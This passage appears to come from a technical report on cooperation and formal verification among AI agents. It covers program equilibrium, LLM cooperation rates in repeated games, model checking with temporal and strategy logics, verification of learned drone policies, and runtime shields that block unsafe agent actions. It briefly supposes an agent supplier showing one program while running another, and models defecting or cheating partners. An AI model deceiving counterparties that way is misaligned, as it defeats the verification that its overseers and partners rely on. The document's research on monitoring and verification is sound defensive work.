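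A supplier's record is also tied to its name, so it carries over even when the supplier changes the model it runs. In Affonso's cooperation games, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and its later GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent. A supplier that upgraded from the first to the second would keep the score it had earned with the first.

### Agents that can read each other's programs

The mechanisms described so far depend on agents' past interactions or the prospect of future ones. Programs can also base cooperation on reading each other's code before they act. ARIA lists this ability, along with the ability to verifiably commit to a course of action, among the advantages AI agents have over people.

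In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined owners submitting programs that can read each other's text to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both owners submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each owner gets 3. An owner who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The threat of defection can therefore sustain cooperation in a single round, without the future rounds it previously required.

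Tennenholtz also proved that this method can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. These outcomes include very unequal ones, so the problem of many equilibria arises here too.

Requiring an exact copy is fragile because adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the other defect (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used a proof instead of comparing the programs' text. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

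When two FairBots meet, each seems to wait for the other. In fact they cooperate, for the following reason:

1. Let A be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If A has a proof, each program finds it, learns that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates. Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore prove "if A is provable, then A is true".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves "if A is provable, then A is true", it also proves A.
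4. So A has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system never proves anything false. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste of points. Their PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

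This case is unusual because the proof produces the cooperation. The agents verify each other and cooperate on that basis, even with no shared history, rather than learning to cooperate first and then being certified by an outside engineer.

The results can be very hard to foresee, however. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. One program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other when the length limit is large, because a proof of defection makes itself true, as FairBot's proof of cooperation does. Another program defects unless it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate, and two copies of it cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty to predict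 this second outcome, roughly 95 percent got it wrong.

They could not prove what happens when the friendly program meets the suspicious one, but they conjectured that the suspicious one exploits it. A friendly program that reads only proofs of up to ten characters can't even establish that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and loses. Raising the limit can make the search much longer, since a plain search takes time exponential in the length of the proof. An owner could supply the proof in advance, so that the programs would only have to check it.

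A program can also run the other program to see what it will do. If both programs always do this, they never finish, because each runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first. They can finish if each sometimes acts without running the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that this approach can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

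### Why this is hard for neural networks

A language model's "program" is a short piece of code that multiplies billions of learned numbers. Another agent could read all of those numbers and still have no practical way to prove that the model will pay for the next batch. The suspicious program of Critch and colleagues defects against any partner it can't analyse, even an honest one, and it would normally be unable to analyse a neural network.

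Two agents that confirm they run the same model still can't be sure of each other's cooperation, because one may have instructions to haggle fairly and the other to cheat. They would also have to compare their instructions, their tools and everything each has read, and even then they may act differently if they choose their words partly at random. Randomness alone is manageable in theory if each agent can prove that the other is likely enough to cooperate. Critch and colleagues show that if two programs each cooperate with probability q once they have proved that the other cooperates at least that often, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 90 percent when q is 0.95.

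Critch and colleagues argue that their results don't strictly require formal logic. An agent would need to represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, but that doesn't show that a particular language model uses them reliably.

Barasz and colleagues point out another obstacle, which is the assumption that the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability. A supplier could show one program and run another, or refuse to show anything. Cryptographic commitments can help tie an agent to the code it has shown. The most practical approach may be to let the networks bargain through small programs that both sides can read, such as one that releases payment only if the other side releases the goods, without trying to read the networks themselves.

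### How language models play

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play against each other and against simple human-like strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games where two players must coordinate on one of several good outcomes.

Payne and Alloui-Cros tested the threshold almost directly. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and told the models how likely the match was to end after each round. The models' overall rates of cooperation were as follows.

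| Chance of another round (δ) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 75% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 25% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini behaved as the theory predicts and nearly stopped cooperating once δ was below 0.5. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament where cooperation made the least sense, and it died out there while Gemini grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players. Both are small models that newer ones have long since overtaken, but a manufacturer that relied on the formula would have predicted Gemini's behavior correctly and been badly wrong about GPT-4o mini's.

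Affonso tested 25 models in games whose length they knew, usually ten rounds. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, so its behavior in the first nine rounds did not predict its behavior in the tenth. The figures for the most capable models are imprecise because those models played only one trial per condition.

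Evidence is mixed on whether models cooperate with strangers. The six recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in single rounds. They cooperated when the game was repeated, but much less when their partners varied. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, by contrast, the Qwen model cooperated in every round whether or not its partner was fixed, and Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 percent with a fixed partner to 88 percent without one. Such models work well with honest strangers, but dishonest ones can easily exploit them.

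Tewolde and colleagues found that two other arrangements worked best among capable models: handing decisions to a mediator whose plan the players know in advance, and signing contracts that attach payments to the players' actions. In the monthly deal, a contract that makes a cheat give the other side 3 points would be enough. Cheating an honest partner would then bring 2 points instead of 5, and each side would score more by being honest, whatever the other did. But the contract's success depends on how reliably someone can establish that the metal was bad before the 3 points change hands.

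*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer memory reduced cooperation in seven families of small open models, although it should help agents that depend on retaliation. Copies of each model played 200 rounds and saw either the last 2 or the last 40. Seeing 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point on average in the models trained only to predict text, and by about 11 points in the versions trained further on preferences or rewards. Those versions did take the future into account, since their choices changed when the instructions described a final round.

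In one of the games, each of three players could give up some of its own payoff to give the other two a larger total benefit. The instructions stated a 99 percent chance of another round. If players responded to any failure to give by never giving again, a δ of 0.91 would have been enough to sustain giving, even at the least generous payoffs. With 40 rounds in view, the fully trained versions gave only 9 to 12 percent of the time.

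## What model checking can prove about interacting agents

Game theory gives conditions under which cooperation can last, but it can't establish what two particular programs will do when they meet. Model checking can, as long as engineers can describe the programs and their surroundings exactly. They write a model M of the system and a formula φ for the property they want, and an algorithm works out whether

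M ⊨ φ,

which reads "M satisfies φ". The result is either a proof that covers every run of the model or an example of a run that breaks the property.

### Two robots and a corridor

Suppose two warehouse robots enter a corridor from opposite ends, and the corridor is wide enough for only one. Each robot is away, waiting at its entrance, or inside, so the pair has 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. At each step, both robots move at the same time. A robot that is away can stay away or come to its entrance, and a robot that is inside leaves. Engineers choose the rule that determines what a waiting robot does. The model consists of the states, the possible moves, and a starting state with both robots away.

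The engineers first try the rule "enter when the corridor looks empty". The property they want is

G ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂),

where G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words, the robots are never both inside. The formula belongs to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how a single run unfolds over time. A model satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do.

The algorithm begins at the starting state and collects every state that the robots can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. It stops when it finds a collision or when no new states turn up. Here it finds a collision after two steps and returns the run as a counterexample:

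(away, away) → (waiting, waiting) → (inside, inside).

The two robots arrived together, saw an empty corridor, and both went in. Months of testing could miss this if the robots rarely arrive at the same moment.

So the engineers have each robot signal when it is waiting, and tell both always to yield to a robot that is waiting or inside. The search now reaches eight of the nine states and never the collision. But if both robots arrive together, each waits for the other forever, which is called deadlock. The collision formula can't reveal this, because two robots that never move never collide. The engineers need a second property,

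G (wait₁ → F in₁),

and the same for robot 2. F means "eventually", so whenever robot 1 is waiting, it will get in at some point. No finite run can break this property, since the robot might still get in later. The counterexample is a run that ends in a loop, known as a lasso:

(away, away) → (waiting, waiting) → (waiting, waiting) → …

A turn variable, set to 1 or 2, solves both problems. A waiting robot enters only if the corridor is empty and either the other robot is away or it is the waiting robot's turn. When it enters, it gives the turn to the other robot. The model now has 18 states, and the robots can reach 12 of them. None of the 12 is a collision, and a waiting robot always gets in within three steps.

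| Rule | Reachable states | Collision | Endless waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter when the corridor looks empty | 9 of 9 | possible | impossible |
| Always yield | 8 of 9 | impossible | possible |
| Turn variable | 12 of 18 | impossible | impossible |

### What a robot knows

The first rule failed because neither robot could see the far entrance. Logics of knowledge can express this. As Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, define it, K₁φ ("robot 1 knows φ") holds in a state if φ is true in every state that robot 1 cannot tell apart from that one. Let enter₁ mean that robot 1 is about to enter. Safe entry then requires

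G (enter₁ → K₁ ¬enter₂).

This is false under the first rule, because robot 1 sees the same empty corridor whether robot 2 is waiting or away. It is true under the turn rule, because robot 1 can see both the signal and the turn.

Agents may also know more together than any of them does alone. Jamroga and Penczek describe two robots that push a carriage between three positions. One sees only the color of the floor and can't distinguish position 0 from position 2. The other feels only the floor's texture and can't distinguish 0 from 1. With the carriage at 0, neither knows where it is, but they could work it out by sharing what they sense. An engineer can use a formula about this combined knowledge to find out which messages a team needs to exchange.

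### What a robot can force

The turn rule works only if both robots follow it, and an engineer can't assume this when the second robot belongs to another company. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, introduced a logic for such cases, usually called ATL. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the agents in coalition C have a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do.

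Suppose robot 1 can see where robot 2 is, and robot 2 may wait or enter as it pleases. Then:

- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂) is true. Robot 1 can rule out a collision by entering only when robot 2 is away.
- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F (in₁ ∧ ¬in₂) is false. Robot 2 can stand at its entrance and go in whenever robot 1 does, so robot 1 can't be sure of ever having the corridor to itself.
- ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ F (in₁ ∧ ¬in₂) is true, because the two can arrange it together.

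So robot 1 needs no trust in robot 2 to stay safe, but it does need some to get through.

Older logics can't express this distinction. In computation tree logic (CTL), EF φ means that some run leads to φ, no matter who has to cooperate. Ferrando and Malvone give the example of a car that wants to overtake another. The CTL formula is true because the car succeeds in some run, but the ATL formula is false because the car in front can accelerate. Alur and colleagues found the same weakness in the specification of a real memory protocol for a multiprocessor computer. The engineers wanted to ensure that no processor would ever be locked out of a memory cell. Their CTL formula required only that the processors could always cooperate to give a processor access, while the ATL version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do.

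ATL also helps with composition. Alur and colleagues point out that a component that can force a result by itself can still do so inside a larger system, whereas a result that was only possible for the component alone may become impossible there.

ATL leaves out incentives, however. Jamroga and Penczek note that logics of this kind analyze the worst case and treat every outcome as either a win or a loss. For the monthly metal trade, the formula "the manufacturer can ensure that the metal is always sound" is false at any discount factor, because the supplier can cheat even when cheating would cost it money. Strategy Logic, a more expressive language, can describe equilibria, but checking its formulas takes far more computation.

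### The cost of more agents

With N robots that have three local states each, the model has 3ᴺ joint states, which is 59,049 for ten robots and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Researchers call this growth the state explosion problem. A program that examined a million states per second would take about an hour to examine every state for twenty robots and six and a half years for thirty.

Alur and colleagues proved that the time needed to check an ATL formula grows linearly with the size of the model if every agent sees the whole state. But they note that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the length of the system's description, so adding one line to describe another robot can triple the work.

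Partial information makes the problem harder in a different way. When agents see the whole state, the algorithm can work backward. It finds the states from which the coalition can force the desired result in one step, then those from which it can force a move into that set, and so on. When an agent sees only part of the state, it has to make the same choice in every state that looks the same to it. In the carriage example, robot 1 could keep the carriage away from position 1 by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2, but it can't tell these two positions apart. The algorithm therefore has to consider whole strategies instead of building one state at a time.

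Ferrando and Malvone summarize the known results for ATL:

| | Agents see the whole state | Agents see part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents remember nothing | polynomial time | polynomial time with an oracle for NP problems |
| Agents remember everything | polynomial time | undecidable |

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a class of hard questions in one step. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Here, a solution is a complete strategy.

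"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Alur and colleagues had announced this result on the basis of unpublished work, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. Their proof turns any computer program, in the form of a Turing machine, into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 each see only one feature of the state, and each must act the same way in histories that look the same to it. The game is built so that this constraint makes their moves copy the machine's computation step by step. The two agents can keep the game in a good state forever, written ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok, exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could check this short formula for every such game would therefore also decide which programs halt, which Turing proved impossible. No faster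 algorithm can overturn this result, because it doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture about running times, as many hardness claims do.

The result rules out one algorithm that works for all systems, but many particular systems can still be checked, and algorithms exist for some broad classes. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves this for an extension of ATL when the agents' information forms a hierarchy, so that each agent sees everything the next one down sees. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) establishes a similar result for Strategy Logic. A company could arrange its own agents in such a hierarchy, with a supervisor that sees all their messages. The manufacturer's and the supplier's agents don't fit this pattern, because each has information the other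 lacks.

### Ways to check larger systems

Symbolic methods handle sets of states without listing their members. With twenty robots, the short formula "robots 1 and 2 are both inside" describes all 3¹⁸ (about 387 million) states in which those two collide. The algorithm works directly on such formulas, for example by transforming this one into a formula for all the states that can lead to a collision in one step. This works very well for sets with compact descriptions but poorly for other sets.

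Abstraction means removing details that don't affect the property. The corridor model already does this, since it records that a robot is inside but not how many centimeters it has traveled. If the simplified model allows every behavior of the original, a proof that something never happens carries over to the original. A counterexample might not carry over, because it may use a move that only the simplified model allows.

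A third approach covers any number of identical agents at once. It relies on a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more can't change the answer. If engineers can show that a corridor rule has a cutoff of four robots, they only have to check systems of up to four to know whether the rule works for a thousand. Kouvaros's *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* surveys such methods, many of which he developed with Alessio Lomuscio. Their tool MCMAS-P was the first to verify rules by which robot swarms gather or forage, for any number of robots.

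The general problem is again undecidable, and some systems have no cutoff. According to Kouvaros, these are often impractical designs in which the number of times a cycle can repeat depends on the exact number of agents. When all agents move in step, a cutoff always exists and an algorithm can compute it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio extended the method to swarms with several roles and to systems that agents can join and leave. They also used it to establish what proportion of faulty robots a swarm can tolerate, which matters because a proof that assumes perfect robots may not hold for a thousand real ones in a warehouse.

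### Agents that contain neural networks

All of this assumes that someone wrote down the agents' rules. A learned controller has a neural network instead of written rules, and the network's inputs, such as distances and speeds, can take infinitely many values.

Verification is still possible for some networks. Many networks consist of units that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Each unit is in one of two modes, and in any fixed combination of modes the whole network is a linear function, which a solver can analyze exactly. The number of combinations makes verification difficult. Deciding whether a network's output stays within given limits for a range of inputs is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of current exact solvers grows exponentially with the size of the network.

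Tools have nevertheless improved quickly. Kouvaros reports that within four years his group's tool VENUS went from verifying networks with a few thousand nodes to networks with millions, including a landing-assistance system from Boeing. But these checks concern a single decision, such as whether slight changes to an image would alter the output. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) found that most available tools work this way. A tool might prove that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses "forward", even with some sensor noise. The same robot could still crash, because small errors that are harmless at each step can add up over many steps.

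Some methods give up certainty for speed. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the situations in which an aircraft collision-avoidance network would choose an unsafe action. A method based partly on sampling mapped about 90 percent of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, went further and verified agents with memory that act over many steps, alone or in groups. Their program first uses a quick method that tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity could have, but this range can be too wide to prove a property that is true. In their small example, the quick method puts a network's output after three steps between 0 and 3, so it can't confirm that the output stays below 2. The program then uses a slower, exact method, which shows that the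 output is always 0.

One way to prove a safety property that has no time limit is to find an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. This method proved that a controller with two layers of 16 nodes would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. For a controller with one layer of 32 nodes, two of four checks timed out after 10,000 seconds. No method can succeed every time, because the problem is undecidable when the property has no time limit, though it is decidable for a fixed number of steps.

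Their multi-agent test used two or four agents that had to spread out over landmarks without colliding. Each agent had two layers of 8 nodes. The checks covered at most nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The largest team had only 64 of these nodes, while a language model has billions of learned numbers. Marzari and colleagues list both multi-agent systems and Transformers, the type of network behind language models, as open problems. Transformers aren't piecewise linear, so the exact methods above don't work on them, and their decisions depend on histories of varying length.

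### What a proof leaves out

The proof for the turn rule assumes that every signal arrives. Suppose both robots are waiting, it is robot 1's turn, and robot 1's signal gets lost. Robot 2 acts as if robot 1 is away and enters. Robot 1 also enters, because it has the turn, and they collide. The proof also fails if a robot breaks down inside the corridor. In that case there is no collision, but the other robot waits forever.

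Models of physical systems nearly always contain such simplifications. Hosseini and colleagues had to replace the curved functions in the physics of their cart and pole with straight segments, so their guarantee applies to the approximate version. Ferrando and Malvone describe a 2012 case in which a faulty update reactivated obsolete trading software on one server, and the software issued millions of unintended orders within minutes. A proof that assumed every server was running the current version would not have covered this failure.

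The specification can also be incomplete, as with the joints that were too strong to break, and a missing requirement is hard to spot in a system with hundreds of formulas. The checker is a program too, and can have bugs that make it accept false proofs.

With language models, model checking fails at an earlier step, because nobody has a usable model M to check. Huang, Peng and Zhao (2022) use formal verification for multi-agent systems that engineers can model explicitly. For the rest, they use learning methods and assess reliability in other ways. A language model is a definite computation, so such an M exists in principle. But if the language model picks each token, or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. Nobody has a compact description of which ones it will write in which circumstances, or a formula for "this message is misleading".

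Engineers can still prove that a small program between the purchasing agent and the bank account does its job. In M, they let the language model write anything at all. The property in ATL is

⟨⟨gate⟩⟩ G ¬(payment without a laboratory result),

where the gate is the small program. This formula can be true even if the language model is incompetent or hostile. But an agent that is free to write anything is also free to write nothing, so no such proof can show that the manufacturer will ever get its parts.

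## Experiments in verifying coordination that agents have learned

Engineers could check the corridor robots because they had written the robots' rules. When a team of agents learns to cooperate, nobody writes its rules or decides what its messages mean. Researchers have nevertheless begun to check such teams, so far in simulation and mostly with fewer than ten agents.

### How agents learn to cooperate and signal

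In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that earned high rewards more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions, called a policy, is usually a neural network. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in the same environment. This is harder because each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others learn. A drone that has learned to pass its partner on the left may hit the partner once it changes sides.

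Agents can learn to exchange messages in the same way. Researchers give them a set of symbols that mean nothing at first. Suppose one drone happens to send symbol 17 when it is near a target, and another happens to fly toward the sender when it receives a 17. The team finds the target sooner and gets a higher reward, so training strengthens both habits. After many repetitions, 17 works as a call for help, although nobody assigned it that meaning. An engineer who wants to check the team has no list of what the symbols mean and can only study how the drones react to them.

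### Drones with 128 signals

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, checked teams of three, five and seven simulated drones that had learned to signal each other. The drones had to capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each drone could detect targets only within two cells, but its messages reached eight cells. Training rewarded captures, with a large bonus for capturing all three, and penalized collisions and wasted time. An episode lasted at most 200 steps.

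At each step, a drone's network produces a list of numbers, and the system replaces it with the closest of 128 stored lists. The drone then sends only the stored list's code number. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), the same two researchers reported that agents using learned messages of this kind performed nearly three times as well in one simulated task as agents that could not communicate.

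The networks were too complicated to verify directly, so Farooq and Iqbal made simpler copies and verified those instead:

1. They recorded 100,000 of the networks' decisions and trained a decision tree for each drone to reproduce them, a step known as distillation. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the nearest target is within three cells, that ends in an action. Each tree had about 1,800 conditions. On decisions they had held back from training, the trees for five drones chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time.
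2. They translated the trees for PRISM, a model checker that calculates how likely an outcome is in a system that involves chance. The translation allowed only whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5 cells" became "squared distance at most 12".
3. A joint model of five drones would have been too large, so they modeled two drones at a time. Simple statistical models, which they fitted to 1,000 further episodes, stood in for the others.
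4. They added up the collision risks of all the pairs, using the rule that

P(any collision) ≤ sum of P(drones i and j collide) over all pairs.

This is the union bound, which holds even if a collision between one pair makes a collision between another pair more likely. Five drones form 10 pairs, and seven form 21.

For five drones, 16 of the 18 properties held, including all five safety properties. The other two failed because the team did not capture all three targets often enough and its drones took on distinct roles in 68.8 percent of episodes, below the required 75 percent. The whole check took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five, and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

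For six of the properties, the researchers also ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Property | Requirement | Trees, model checked | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Always keeping a minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
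| Capturing all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Capturing a target together | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The 48.2 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 73.8 percent task success rate that the paper gives for the same networks, since every episode ends after 200 steps.

The form of the messages greatly affected the check. Farooq and Iqbal also trained teams that sent lists of numbers without reducing them to 128 codes. Those teams did almost as well at the task, but their trees matched the networks only about 85 percent of the time, and checking them took around three hours instead of 52 minutes. Designers may therefore be able to make learned communication easier to verify without giving up much performance.

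### From the copies to the networks

The model checker examined the trees, but the drones fly with the networks. If a tree and its network disagree on 2.1 percent of actions, then over 200 steps they will almost certainly disagree at least once. In the worst case, every disagreement leads to a crash. Farooq and Iqbal derive a limit for this case by adding the possible disagreements to the trees' collision risk:

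collision risk of the networks ≤ 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2.

No probability can exceed 1, so this limit is useless, as they acknowledge. For the formula to guarantee a risk below 1 percent, the trees would have to match the networks on 99.9965 percent of actions.

The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulated episodes. The collision rate was 0.2 percent, or about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes, which is enough by itself to show with high confidence that the rate in the simulator is below 1 percent. So for this property, the model checking added little to ordinary testing. It did give engineers a readable version of the policy, including short branches of 8 to 15 conditions that lead to collision-prone decisions.

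The trees did slightly worse than the networks on all six properties, so the estimates were conservative here. The safety figures may have matched more closely than the others because only 7 percent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, while 68 percent occurred in crowded areas where a drone had at least three others within message range. But the method does not guarantee that disagreements will be rare in dangerous situations.

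The pairwise sum has a problem too. The union bound is valid only if the risks that go into it are correct, and these are estimates, because each pair's behavior depends on drones that the model replaces with statistics. Farooq and Iqbal put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair. For seven drones, that comes to

21 × 0.08 = 1.68 percentage points.

They conclude that the total stays well below the 1 percent limit, but 1.68 percent is already above it. Adding the estimated risk of 0.41 percent gives 2.09 percent. Even with five drones, the same sum gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1 percent.

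The true error is probably much smaller. The 0.08 comes from a test in which halving the statistical models' data changed the whole team's collision risk by that amount, so applying it to every pair may overstate the error many times over. For three drones, few enough to model together, the pairwise method gave 0.12 percent and the joint model 0.10 percent. These are good reasons to believe the estimate, but they aren't a worst-case guarantee.

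Two other limits come from the specification. The results apply to drones that start in random positions, and a team that takes off from one crowded corner could be much less safe. The specification counts a collision only when two drones occupy the same cell, so it doesn't count one when two drones swap neighboring cells and pass through each other.

### Checking the networks without a copy

Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, avoids differences between a copy of the trained networks and the originals by running the originals. In each state the team can reach, his tool adds to the model only the consequences of the actions the networks choose, which keeps the model small.

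In one test, three agents took turns moving on a 4-by-4 grid to collect coins. The tool found only 199 reachable states and calculated in 47 seconds that the agents had a 36 percent chance of colliding. Gross had not tried to train good agents, so the result is little evidence of how safe such teams usually are, but the agents' average rewards would not have revealed the probability of a collision.

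The method also handled 100 agents in a game of chance with only 100 reachable states. The tool did not finish within 24 hours on a full battle between two characters from the game Pokémon, but it finished a shortened battle in under seven minutes by examining 6,720 states. A conventional model of the shortened battle, which included every action the players could have taken, had more than 31 million states and ran out of memory.

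These results apply to the networks that will actually play, as long as the model of the game is accurate. But the agents in these tests saw the whole game state and sent no messages, so the drones would have been harder to verify.

### Shields

Engineers can also restrict what a policy can do instead of verifying it. A shield is a runtime monitor that removes unsafe actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses. The gate between the purchasing agent and the bank account is a simple shield.

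Shields become more complicated when safety depends on what several agents do at once. Suppose two robots are waiting at opposite ends of the narrow corridor. Three of their four joint actions are safe:

(wait, wait), (enter, wait), (wait, enter).

A central shield that controls both robots can allow all three safe combinations. If the robots can't communicate, each needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of entries from the two lists has to be safe. If both lists include "enter", the robots could collide. Engineers could remove "enter" from both lists, so that each robot is safe whatever the other does, but then neither ever gets through. A better solution is to let robot 1 enter while robot 2's shield makes it wait.

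*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* turns such commitments into contracts. In one of its six simulated tasks, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back. An ordinary shield for the runner must guard against its partners stepping off their plates at any moment, so it never lets the runner into a doorway. Under a contract, the partners' shields keep them on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can depend on the doors staying open. In three of the six tasks, engineers could not build ordinary separate shields for the stated safety rule.

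A program searches for contracts before training begins and keeps only those it can prove safe. For a line of cars, it considered 12,001 combinations of commitments and certified 22. The agents then try only certified contracts during training and settle on those that bring the highest reward, so every training episode is safe too, provided that the model of the environment is correct. Training took between half an hour and about an hour, roughly as long as with ordinary shields, but these times exclude the search for contracts. All the teams had two or three learning agents.

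In Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the agents see only part of a small grid and cannot communicate. Each agent's shield keeps track of the situations that fit what the agent has seen, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. To separate the effect of the shields from that of learning, the researchers first used agents that moved at random. These are some of their results on a grid of 4 by 4 cells, nine of which were blocked:

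| Agents | Range of sight | Shield | Collided | All reached their targets | Shield found no safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | 27.3% | – |
| 2 | 2 cells | cautious | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Both shields prevented every collision, even though the agents had learned nothing. The cautious shield did so largely by keeping the agents in place. The permissive one was much more useful, but in two of the five runs with three agents that could see only one cell, it ran out of actions it could guarantee were safe. A real robot still has to do something at that point, and standing still may not be safe if another robot is approaching.

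Yang and Yoshida then trained pairs of agents on a smaller grid. Agents that had learned to avoid a penalty for collisions still collided occasionally, while those with shields never did. The best results came from combining the permissive shield with agents that had learned to reach their targets. As in the drone study, however, two agents swapping cells does not count as a collision.

### Certificates that a network learns

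A certificate is a mathematical function that makes a proof about a system easy to check. Suppose a car follows another that drives at a steady speed, and each second it corrects half of the difference between the current gap, d, and a target of 10 meters:

next d = d + 0.5 × (10 − d) = 0.5d + 5.

An engineer can use the function h(d) = d − 2 to prove that the gap never falls below 2 meters. If h is zero or more now, then d is at least 2, so the next gap is at least 6 and h is still positive. Gaps of 2 meters or more are therefore an invariant. A second function, V(d) = |d − 10|, halves at every step, which proves that the car also settles at its target distance of 10 meters. Control engineers call h a barrier function and V a Lyapunov function.

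In a line of cars, each car also reacts to the errors of the car ahead. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give a condition under which checks of individual cars add up to a guarantee for the whole line. In a simplified form without outside disturbances, each car's certificate has to satisfy

next Vᵢ ≤ a × Vᵢ + b × Vᵢ₋₁, with a + b < 1,

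where Vᵢ₋₁ belongs to the car ahead. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, the largest error in the line shrinks by at least 10 percent per step, however many cars there are. A steady error of 1 meter at the front also fades as it travels back, to at most 11 centimeters by the tenth car behind. If b were 0.6, it could grow to more than 6 meters. Drivers know this effect from motorways, where one tap on the brakes can bring the traffic behind to a standstill.

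When a neural network drives the car, people usually can't find such functions by hand. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) therefore train the controller together with other networks that serve as h and V. A separate program called Marabou then searches for any state in which the conditions for h and V fail. If it finds one, the researchers add that state and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data, retrain, and repeat the check. They stop when Marabou proves that the conditions hold for every state in the range they specified.

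Training and checking took about 37 minutes for a line of three vehicles and two hours for six. The attempt with 30 did not finish. The certified controller had an error about 12 percent larger than the original in following the desired speed, but kept slightly more time before a possible collision.

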